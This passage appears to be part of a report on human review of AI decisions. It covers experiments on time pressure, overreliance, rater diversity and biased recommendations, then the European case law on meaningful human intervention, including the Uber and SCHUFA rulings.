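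Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes followed wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The assistant alone was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Students using it were on average about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the gain from using the assistant may therefore have come from accepting its correct recommendations, and a worse assistant might not have produced it.

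Everyone had the same ten-minute limit, so the experiment measures the effect of the assistant but not the effect of extra time. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A review queue also needs a default for unfinished reviews. Dismissing a flag when time runs out turns some unfinished reviews into misses, and confirming it turns some into wrongful actions.

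Worledge and colleagues caution that their unaided students did better than the court. In a sample of 92 requests, six had a defect that ruled out judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. The students had a checklist and more than twice the court's average time. If students had four minutes, the assistant might make more difference to accuracy, but it would save no time if those with and without it both used the full four minutes.

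### More marks or better detection

In a study of AI-made adverts, showing reviewers the faults flagged by AI slowed them down and led them to mark far more faults. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers' company, Anoki, checks 15-second video adverts for products in online catalogues. AI models called judges look for faults such as garbled labels or missing parts. Reviewers accept or reject each finding and add any other faults they notice.

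Five employees reviewed 120 adverts with the findings on screen. Two reviewers, R1 and R2, later checked 60 of the same adverts without the findings. With findings, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Without them, R1 and R2 marked it as wrong in an average of 26%. R1 had not seen the adverts before. R2 had reviewed them with findings about two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of the scenes that time and 19% without findings.

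Accepting a finding adds it to the reviewer's answer, so some increase in marks is unsurprising. The extra marks could be real faults that reviewers would otherwise miss, or false alarms that they accept too readily.

A separate test of the product judge seems to support the second explanation. People who hadn't seen its output labelled 120 other scenes and found 29 with faults. The judge flagged 56 of those scenes, of which 26 were faulty, for a precision of 46%. Yet reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of the judge's findings.

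Those figures can be reconciled if faults were more common in the main study. In the test, the judge flagged 90% of the faulty scenes and 33% of the good ones. On the 60 adverts, it flagged 68% of all scenes. If the same rates applied there, the share $d$ of faulty scenes would satisfy

$$0.90\,d + 0.33\,(1-d) = 0.68$$

so $d$ would be about 61%, and about 81% of the judge's flags would be correct. In that case reviewers were right to accept most findings, and R1 and R2 missed more than half of the faulty scenes when working alone. But if only 24% of the scenes were faulty, as in the separate test, at least 34 of every 58 marks made with findings were mistakes.

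The test labels can't show which of these possibilities is right, because the people who made them also worked without findings. The researchers acknowledge that these labellers miss subtle defects. When the judge flags a defect that the labellers missed, the correct flag counts as a false alarm, which makes the judge look worse than it is.

Reviewers didn't approve everything the software flagged. They accepted 90% of the findings about garbled text, which are easy to verify by looking, but only 61% of those about shape, colour or markings, and they rejected 153 of the 187 lines flagged for mispronunciation. Without findings, R1 and R2 barely agreed about which products were wrong (kappa = 0.17), so at least one of them must have been making many mistakes. The findings probably improved detection, but it is unknown how many of the extra marks were correct. To find out, Agarwaal and colleagues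 could have people compare a random sample of those scenes with the catalogue photos, without telling them which scenes the software had flagged.

More time did not make up for the missing findings. In unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, the median time for reviews with findings, R1 and R2 marked 35% of scenes. The majority marked 65% on the same adverts with findings. The reviewers chose how long to take and may have spent more time on adverts that looked bad, so this comparison can't show what a longer minimum time would do. It does suggest that they sometimes lacked a hint about where to look, not just time.

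The advert reviews took longer with findings (a median of 4.1 minutes) than without (2.9 minutes), whereas the court assistant saved time. The law students could skip much of a long search, but the advert reviewers had only a few short scenes to watch and had to respond to every finding.

### One time target for easy and hard items

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, measured how long people spend on moderation decisions without time pressure. He showed each of 1,854 American adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Decisions took a median of 11.4 seconds and a mean of 15.3. Even the median is more than nine times the disputed 1.2-second average in the Cigna case.

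Davidson varied the difficulty of choosing between two posts by randomizing which slur, if any, each contained. The choice is easy when one post has a racist slur and the other has none, but when both contain the same slur, people have to consider the topic, the author and the replies. Participants took 31% longer over these pairs than over other pairs. They took 69% longer when neither post contained a slur than when one had a racist slur and the other had none.

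Suppose that 80% of the items in a queue are easy and take 10 seconds each, and the other 20% are hard and take 17 seconds. The average is 11.4 seconds. If a company makes this the limit for every item, reviewers have more time than they need for the easy items and a third less than they need for the hard ones. A daily quota based on the same average does less harm, because reviewers can save time on easy items and spend it on hard ones. Once software takes over the easy items, reviewers lose that spare time unless the quota falls too.

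Even in a less artificial mix, many decisions would exceed a limit based on the average. Response times in Davidson's experiment roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow decisions. Given his mean and median, about 35% of decisions would take longer than the mean, and about 5% would take more than 40 seconds. Some of these decisions are slow because the reader is slow, not because the post is hard.

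Davidson could not measure accuracy because the choices had no correct answers, but the alien experiment offers some evidence about hard items. Swaroop and colleagues divided the people who received mixed assistance under the timers by how often they followed faulty advice. The half who followed it most often scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The order made no difference to their accuracy on easy puzzles. This exploratory analysis of a small group suggests that a rule slowing everyone down would waste time on easy items and on people who already check the advice.

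To give hard items more time, a company must recognise them in advance. Davidson gave the same pairs to six AI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They wrote 51% to 306% more when both posts contained the same slur. Averaged over each combination of slurs, the amount they wrote correlated strongly with human response times (0.85 to 0.93), but the correlations for individual decisions were only 0.15 to 0.19. A company could therefore use the length of a model's reasoning to help set time allowances for types of content, but it would be a poor guide to how long a reviewer needs for a particular post.

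### Deadlines, chosen speed, fatigue and practice

Reviewers may work quickly because of a deadline, because they want to finish, because they are tired and have stopped checking carefully, or because practice has made them more efficient. Relaxing the deadline helps directly only in the first case. Most comparisons of fast and slow reviews can't separate these causes, because the researchers did not control how long people took.

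| Comparison | How the difference arose | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Timers or no timers (Swaroop and colleagues) | Random assignment | Timers caused more overreliance when advice came first |
| Countdown or no countdown (Rosbach and colleagues) | Everyone did both, starting with one at random | The countdown increased reliance; its effect on the size of errors is uncertain |
| AI or no AI for pathologists (Rosbach and colleagues) | AI always came second | An association, since practice may have contributed |
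| Assistant or no assistant (Worledge and colleagues) | Random assignment | The assistant caused better accuracy and faster reviews |
| Findings shown or hidden (Agarwaal and colleagues) | Findings came first, and the group of reviewers changed | More marks with findings, probably because of them |
| Short or long reviews of adverts (Agarwaal and colleagues) | Reviewers chose their own pace | An association only |
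| Same or different slurs (Davidson) | Random choice of posts | Harder choices caused longer response times |

People speed up as they learn a task, so Davidson adjusted for how many pairs each person had already judged. Swaroop and colleagues first tried an experiment in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared. Overreliance on early advice averaged 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be chance. The researchers therefore ran their main experiment with separate groups. If reviewers also stay fast at work, a company that relaxes its quota may have to wait for them to slow down, and a short trial could wrongly suggest that extra time makes no difference. Nobody in the experiment worked for more than 20 minutes, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

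Both advert reviewers sped up when they worked without findings, but only R2 marked fewer faults. R2's median review time fell from 4.4 minutes over the first 20 adverts to 1.9 over the next 20 and 1.5 over the last 20. The share of scenes R2 marked as having the wrong product fell from 25% to 21% and then 12%. The later adverts were not better, since the majority had marked 56%, 54% and 62% of scenes in the three groups when findings were available. R1 also sped up, from 4.3 minutes to 2.5, but marked 31%, 37% and 30% of scenes.

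Agarwaal and colleagues describe R2's attention as fading. That is plausible, but R2 was seeing the adverts for the second time and may have been bored or keen to finish. R1's faster reviews look more like the effect of practice, although a steady number of marks doesn't prove that the marks were right. Both explanations are uncertain because only one person showed each pattern and the researchers added the analysis after seeing the results. A manager who had only the review times would have seen both reviewers getting faster and could have judged both to be efficient.

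## Experiments on who reviews

Two reviewers who spend equally long on the same item can still disagree, either because one made a mistake or because their backgrounds may lead them to see it differently. To tell these causes apart, researchers ask many people from several groups to judge the same AI outputs, then check whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. Studies of chatbot conversations and generated images have found such group differences, but people within a group also disagree a great deal.

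### Chatbot conversations and 104 raters

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the more balanced of their two sets, 123 Americans each judged the last reply in all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

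Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. If five raters split three to two, nobody can tell whether the split is related to group membership. A hundred raters make the comparison possible, though still rough. With 22 people in each of two groups, the difference between their "unsafe" shares on one conversation has a margin of error of up to 30 percentage points. Adding conversations helps only partly, because the same 22 people in each group rate them all, and a group that happens to include several strict people will look strict across all the conversations.

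Aroyo and colleagues mainly compare how much the members of each group agree, and which group agrees most depends on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement after correcting for chance, while White raters were more likely than other groups to give their own group's most common answer. These results can differ because members of a group that rates nearly every conversation safe will often agree, even if they disagree about which conversations are unsafe.

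A trust and safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A diverse crowd therefore doesn't necessarily catch more harm than a few specialists, at least when the majority decides, since a conversation that 40% of raters find unsafe still gets the verdict "safe".

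The second set covers 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. Some of the conversations are very mild. In one that *SimBench* (2025) reprints, the user says everything is fine and the chatbot replies that the user needn't talk to it. Raters could disagree about such a reply because of culture, mood or a misreading, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from noise.

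### Generated images and 30 groups

A later study recruited more people in each group and showed each person fewer items. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE from ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the text prompt that produced it. The 637 raters fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, with about 21 people in each. Each person rated around 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for themselves and once for how other people would see the image. The session took 37 minutes on average, or about 40 seconds per image, which is close to the pace of a social media moderator.

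The effect sizes are small. Each figure below is the chance that a person from the first group gives a higher score than a person from the second group when they score comparable images. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black rater above White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Woman above man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Youngest group (18–27) above oldest (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

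These were the largest differences for harm to oneself. Rastogi and colleagues found all of them statistically significant, including the age difference, which is too small to matter in practice. With about 32,000 ratings, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The ratings also aren't independent, since each person gave about 50, and the researchers don't mention adjusting for that in their description of the test.

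Black raters gave a mean score of 1.2 for harm to themselves, while White raters gave 0.77. When asked about harm to other people, White raters averaged 1.15, close to Black raters' score for themselves. Asking raters about harm to others instead of themselves may therefore make the result depend less on who answers.

To separate group views from individual ones, the researchers divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest ratio, 1.38. Their agreement was 0.33 with each other and 0.24 with everyone else, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Latino and East Asian raters aged 44 and over had ratios of 0.83, so they agreed more with outsiders than among themselves.

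Some high ratios could be luck, because the researchers tested 41 groupings and about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Twelve passed, and three still passed after correcting for the number of tests: Black raters as a whole, and Black raters in each of the two younger age bands. The evidence for a shared view is therefore good for these raters and weak for most other groups.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small review panels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed, or about one in 18. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary queue, since the researchers chose images on which earlier reviewers had disagreed.

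The way they chose the images also weakens one of their main conclusions. They found that "policy raters", reviewers trained in safety guidelines, missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. But all the images came from a contest whose entrants had submitted them as unsafe, and for 366 of the 1,000 chosen, all the policy raters had disagreed with the entrant. By the published counts, a majority of policy raters had called about 53% of the contest's images unsafe, but only 24% of those in DIVE. The policy raters look lenient partly because the sample contains so many images they had passed. Their backgrounds are also unknown, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of identity.

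### How a panel dilutes a minority view

Suppose a group makes up a share $q$ of the reviewer pool, and a company draws $n$ reviewers at random for each item. The chance that exactly $k$ of them belong to the group is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

For a panel of five this gives:

| Group's share of the pool | No members on the panel | One or two members | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
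| 10% | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| 20% | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% | 67% | 16% |
| 40% | 8% | 60% | 32% |

At 20%, the group has somebody on two panels out of three, but can outvote the others on only one panel in 17.

Members of a group don't need a majority of the seats on a review panel if other reviewers agree with them. Suppose the group makes up 20% of reviewers, and 70% of its members and 30% of everyone else would call a certain post harmful. A reviewer drawn at random would call it harmful with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, and a majority of a five-person panel would do so 28% of the time. If all five were group members, a majority would call it harmful 84% of the time.

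Reserving one of the five seats for the group gives a 27% chance of a "harmful" verdict, slightly less than a random draw does. The rule removes panels with no group members, but also those with several, which were the most likely to find the post harmful. The company could then truthfully report that every panel included a member of the group, even though the group's influence on the verdict had not grown.

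A larger panel is even less likely to side with the minority. With 101 reviewers, the chance of a "harmful" majority is below 1%, because a panel that large rarely leans toward the group's view by chance. Adding reviewers makes verdicts more consistent, but this is an improvement only if the majority is right.

### Weighted votes and simulated juries

A company that wants the group to have more say can count its votes separately. If a share $a$ of the group and a share $b$ of the others call the post harmful, and the group's view has weight $w$, the combined score is

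$$H = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, the score passes one half only if $w$ is above 0.5. The group then has more weight than everyone else combined, although it is a fifth of the pool. That may be reasonable for a slur aimed at the group, but it would be hard to defend for a post about tax policy. Someone has to judge what weight is appropriate for each kind of material.

Weights also increase the role of chance in small panels, because the verdict depends heavily on which member of the group fills a reserved seat. If the group has one reserved seat that carries half the total weight, and ties count as harmless, the post gets a "harmful" verdict 53% of the time. In 30% of cases, the member in that seat will see nothing wrong with the post.

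Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe a way around this that uses predicted votes. Their software learns from a set of items that people from different groups have already labelled, and builds a model of how each of those people judges. For a new item, it works as follows:

1. The developer specifies a jury by giving seats to people with certain characteristics.
2. The software draws people from the dataset to fill the seats and predicts each one's verdict.
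3. It repeats the draw many times, averages each jury's predictions, and reports the median of those averages.

In the example, a single real panel with three of its five seats reserved for the group would call the post harmful 58% of the time. If its predictions were accurate, jury learning would output "harmful" every time, because repeated draws remove the effect of who happens to serve. With two reserved seats, it would output "harmless".

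| Rule | Who decides how much the group counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whoever recruits the pool | Outvotes a minority even when its members largely agree |
| Group-weighted vote | Whoever sets the weights | One person may stand for a whole group |
| Jury learning | Whoever assigns the seats | Depends on how well software predicts people |

Jury learning requires a company to state whose judgment it is using, which a majority vote leaves implicit. But if few members of a group labelled the original data, or if slang has changed since, the simulated jurors may not vote as real members of that group would.

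A cheaper substitute is to ask a language model to answer as a member of a group, but DIVE gives little support for that. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small open model to rate the images as a member of each of the 30 groups. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with the groups' real ratings, compared with 0.02 when the prompt named no group. Naming the group may not explain the improvement, because only the prompts that did so also told the model which end of the scale meant "unsafe". Jury learning instead trains a model on individuals' past labels, but its predictions also need checking against real votes.

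### Error or information

A company should train reviewers until they give the same answer if their disagreement is mostly due to error. But if they disagree because an output harms some groups more than others, that training could remove the only warning of the harm.

Some disagreement is plainly error, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the reviewer's background. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Experts had established the correct figures, and participants judged only about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

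Training towards agreement can still go wrong on such a task. On one table, a correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. If five people, each with a 21% chance of accepting it, voted independently, the majority would be right about 7% of the time. Beck and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be a sign of a difficult or ambiguous item and shouldn't be dismissed as noise.

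Aroyo and colleagues argue that raters from different backgrounds bring different social experiences to judgments of harm, and that a single "correct" label hides these differences. The best evidence for their position is that Black raters in DIVE agreed with each other more than with other raters, which error alone would not explain.

Not every dissent is informative, though. In the panel example, where the group and the others differed by 40 percentage points, group membership explains only 11% of the variance in votes. The rest comes from differences between people in the same group, and some of it may be carelessness. Having reviewers judge some items twice, weeks apart, would help separate carelessness from settled views, because a careless answer will often change the second time, while a settled view should mostly stay the same.

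### The case for a single policy

Even if disagreement is informative, there is a good case for applying one policy to everyone. People who lose an account should have been able to learn the rule beforehand, and two users who post the same joke should get the same result, whichever reviewers are on shift. A single policy also makes appeals possible, because the second reviewer needs something to check the first decision against.

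The objection is that the policy reflects its writers' sense of what is harmful. If they never thought of a certain insult, reviewers can apply the policy with perfect consistency and miss that insult every time. High agreement among trained reviewers shows that they understand the policy the same way, but it isn't evidence that the policy covers the harm.

Much of the conflict goes away if a company separates the question "Does this post break the rule?" from "Does this post harm people like you?" The first should have one answer, and reviewers who get it wrong need training. People can honestly disagree about the second, and companies should use their answers when writing and revising the rule. They could put this question to large, varied samples of the kind DIVE used, then have reviewers apply the resulting policy uniformly. Some rules would still require judgment, for example about whether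 a phrase "dehumanises" someone.

One person hired from each group cannot reliably speak for that group. Even among the young Black raters, the most cohesive group in DIVE, agreement was only 0.33. A company that asks its one Black reviewer whether Black users will find an image offensive is therefore relying on a sample of one. The practice may also burden the reviewer, who would see more material that attacks people like them.

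DIVE's ethnic categories are also crude. Its "South Asian" raters include people from Southeast Asia, and its "East Asian" raters include people from the Middle East. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. A South Asian rater in London may know little about an insult current in Hyderabad, so recruiting by ethnicity doesn't solve the shortage of moderators who know a language and its local context. DIVE's form let raters answer "unsure" because they lacked the cultural context. A review queue could send items marked this way to someone who has that context.

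### Reviewers given biased recommendations

Two large experiments on hiring and lending suggest that people mostly don't notice and correct the bias in discriminatory software, even though human review is a common safeguard based on the assumption that they will.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 Italians and Germans do sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would perform well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither.

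In 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants favoured women when they worked without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The warning evidently didn't prevent this discrimination. Participants followed the fair system no more readily than the discriminatory one.

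But participants didn't follow either AI system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

A weak influence can change the overall result if it always acts in the same direction. Participants' reasons for overriding the AI varied and partly cancelled out, while the generic AI's suggestions consistently favored men. A reviewer who has rejected many suggestions may feel independent and still contribute to a discriminatory pattern that is visible only in the totals.

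Participants' own preferences mattered about equally with and without AI. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. An all-Italian team might have offset some of the generic AI's bias towards Germans, but only by adding its own bias towards Italians. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

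In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much closer adherence. In their University of Washington study, 528 Americans saw sets of five CVs, all with men's names. Each set had two suitable White candidates, two suitable candidates who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one who was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three for interview. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias.

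For well-paid jobs, the choices tracked the recommendations closely:

| AI's recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who picked mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly favour White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly favour the other group | 0% | 9% |

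Under the strongest bias towards White candidates, 90% of selections were mostly White, but White candidates got 63% of the places. This is because anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so "mostly White" always means two out of three. Each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, which is a serious disadvantage for equally qualified people.

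Participants also had no strong reason to reject the AI's advice, because the four CVs they saw were equally good. The experiment shows that people pass on a bias when nothing else separates the candidates, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so against a clearly better CV. It can't show whether more time would have helped, because everyone had the same four minutes.

Even participants who thought poorly of the recommendations shifted towards them. Neither their hiring experience nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations between race and status helped predict their choices. Taking the test before the task seemed to increase selection of candidates who defied the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. On this evidence, screening reviewers for prejudice would help less than fixing the recommendations.

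*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, cites a finding that British child welfare experts corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. These experts may have information about a family that the software doesn't, whereas the participants in the hiring experiments had little beyond what was on the screen.

### Attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues asked whether people's general opinion of AI affects how well they check it. They surveyed 3,187 Americans about AI and automation, and a week later invited them to the emissions task without mentioning that it was connected to the survey. Of those surveyed, 1,230 did the task, and the other participants in the task had not answered the survey.

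People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. It is still a correlation because attitudes can't be randomly assigned, and sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

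The task also favoured sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, most of the sceptics' extra rejections would have been of correct suggestions, and sceptics might have been the less accurate group. A sceptic would also have the advantage in a review queue where most flags are mistaken, but might dismiss some of the correct ones.

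The researchers also varied the task. Making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong had no clear effect on later answers, and neither did offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, which led them to reject fewer wrong suggestions and fewer right ones. They let more errors through but avoided enough mistaken corrections to make up for it. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for participants who only had to click "incorrect".

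Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. A company that recruits reviewers in the usual way, without asking what they think of AI, may therefore get a team that tends to accept the AI's suggestions.

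## Contesting reviewed decisions in Europe: Uber drivers and platform users

People who lose an account or a post because a reviewer confirmed a flag can object that the review wasn't genuine or that the reviewer got it wrong. Uber drivers made the first objection in Amsterdam under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Social media users usually make the second, and the Digital Services Act lets them complain to the platform and then to an outside body.

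### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber accused four drivers of fraud, cut off their access to its driver app and told each of them that the decision was final. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the drivers got no details of what they had supposedly done, while Uber's message to the fourth described the behaviour. With support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, the drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

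Uber said it used software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. When ERAF produced a signal, employees on a risk team in Kraków investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. Two of them had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation in March 2021 (WageIndicator's *March 2021* gives the date as the 11th) and relied on it to find meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard much the same explanation and rejected it for three of the four drivers.

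### Why two signatures were not enough

The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the Kraków employees had contributed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that its staff investigated every case manually, but did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) quotes the court as also noting that Uber had not made the employees' qualifications and knowledge clear.

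The outcome was different for the driver whose message had given details. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The judges found it plausible that a person had been involved in his case.

An interview is useful because a driver can supply facts that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour. It does less to show that the interviewer could or would change the result, since a company could add a short call to its procedure, read out the accusation and close the account whatever the driver says.

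Uber might have made a stronger case by showing how often its staff rejected ERAF's signals. Suppose 98% of the signals were correct. A careful team would reject about 20 out of 1,000, so rejecting none would be strong evidence that nobody was checking. But with only 50 signals, a careful team would have nothing to reject about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). A court would therefore need the team's whole record rather than a handful of cases.

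The ruling on human involvement concerned Uber's procedure and doesn't establish whether the drivers had committed fraud. Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases, calls the drivers innocent. The court did recognise that the accusation was serious, since they lost their income from the app and a fraud finding might also affect their taxi licences.

### Four parts of real human involvement

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of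 automated decision making* also describes these safeguards.

The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that many automated systems supplement human judgment and so appear to fall outside it. Taken literally, this wording would let a company avoid the prohibition by paying someone to approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

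Official guidance from Europe's data protection authorities tries to prevent this. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a case note on the Uber rulings, summarises it: the involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance also expects that person to consider all the relevant data. Together with the Uber judgment, this gives a test in four parts:

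| Part | What Uber offered | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Protocols that told staff to look beyond the software's signal | No sign that staff had heard from three of the drivers |
| Competence | A specialised risk team | Nothing about its members' qualifications or knowledge |
| Authority | Both employees had to agree, so either could block a closure | No obvious gap on paper |
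| Actual consideration | A claim that staff investigated each case | No explanation of how they had influenced the result |

Neither the courts nor the guidance present these four parts as a formal checklist, and none of the parts is a minimum review time. A very short review can be evidence that nobody considered the file, as in the Cigna case, but a reviewer without the authority to change the result would fail the test even after spending an hour on the file.

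A driver can't easily find out any of this from outside the company. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made a decision. The Amsterdam appeal judges therefore expected the company to explain its own process. American patients have a harder time when an insurer holds the records and denies that an algorithm handled their claim.

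### When a score is already the decision

A bank employee may sign a loan refusal even when a credit agency's score in effect determines the outcome. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions.

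Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the three conditions the judges applied: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Only the first was in serious doubt. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the order reproduced by the law firm Michalsons puts it. In this case, the German court that referred the questions said a low score almost always led to a refusal.

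The CJEU worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, OQ would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank might not know, while SCHUFA would know but wouldn't have to explain. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering lenders whose employees take part in the process but follow the score almost every time.

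This makes it harder for two companies to evade Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. A software vendor that sells fraud flags to an employer may be making decisions itself if the employer nearly always acts on the flags. The ruling doesn't specify how often a client has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. As with Uber's fraud signals, a high rate of agreement may only mean that most of the flags are right.

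Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that in the judgment the CJEU also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. That matters for drivers or borrowers who don't know software was involved.

### The explanation a person can demand

To contest a decision, people need to know why it was made. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company sued by drivers, argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that refusing all information was neither proportionate nor necessary. According to Metikoš, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand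 the reasons for decisions.

Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case involving two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that daily rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days of delay.

The CJEU went further in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a company might explain how far a change in the data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with two more years at the same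 address. If the company claims that some information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The Amsterdam judges held that the right to an explanation under Article 15 covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore lost on this point too. A person had probably been involved in his case, so he couldn't claim the same information about the software. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

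A company therefore has two reasons to claim human review. The claim lets it avoid the prohibition on automated decisions and may also let it avoid explaining the software. A reviewer who spends a minute confirming a flag could leave the person affected worse off than no reviewer would, because the flag still largely determines the outcome but is harder to challenge.

### Suspensions that nobody reviewed

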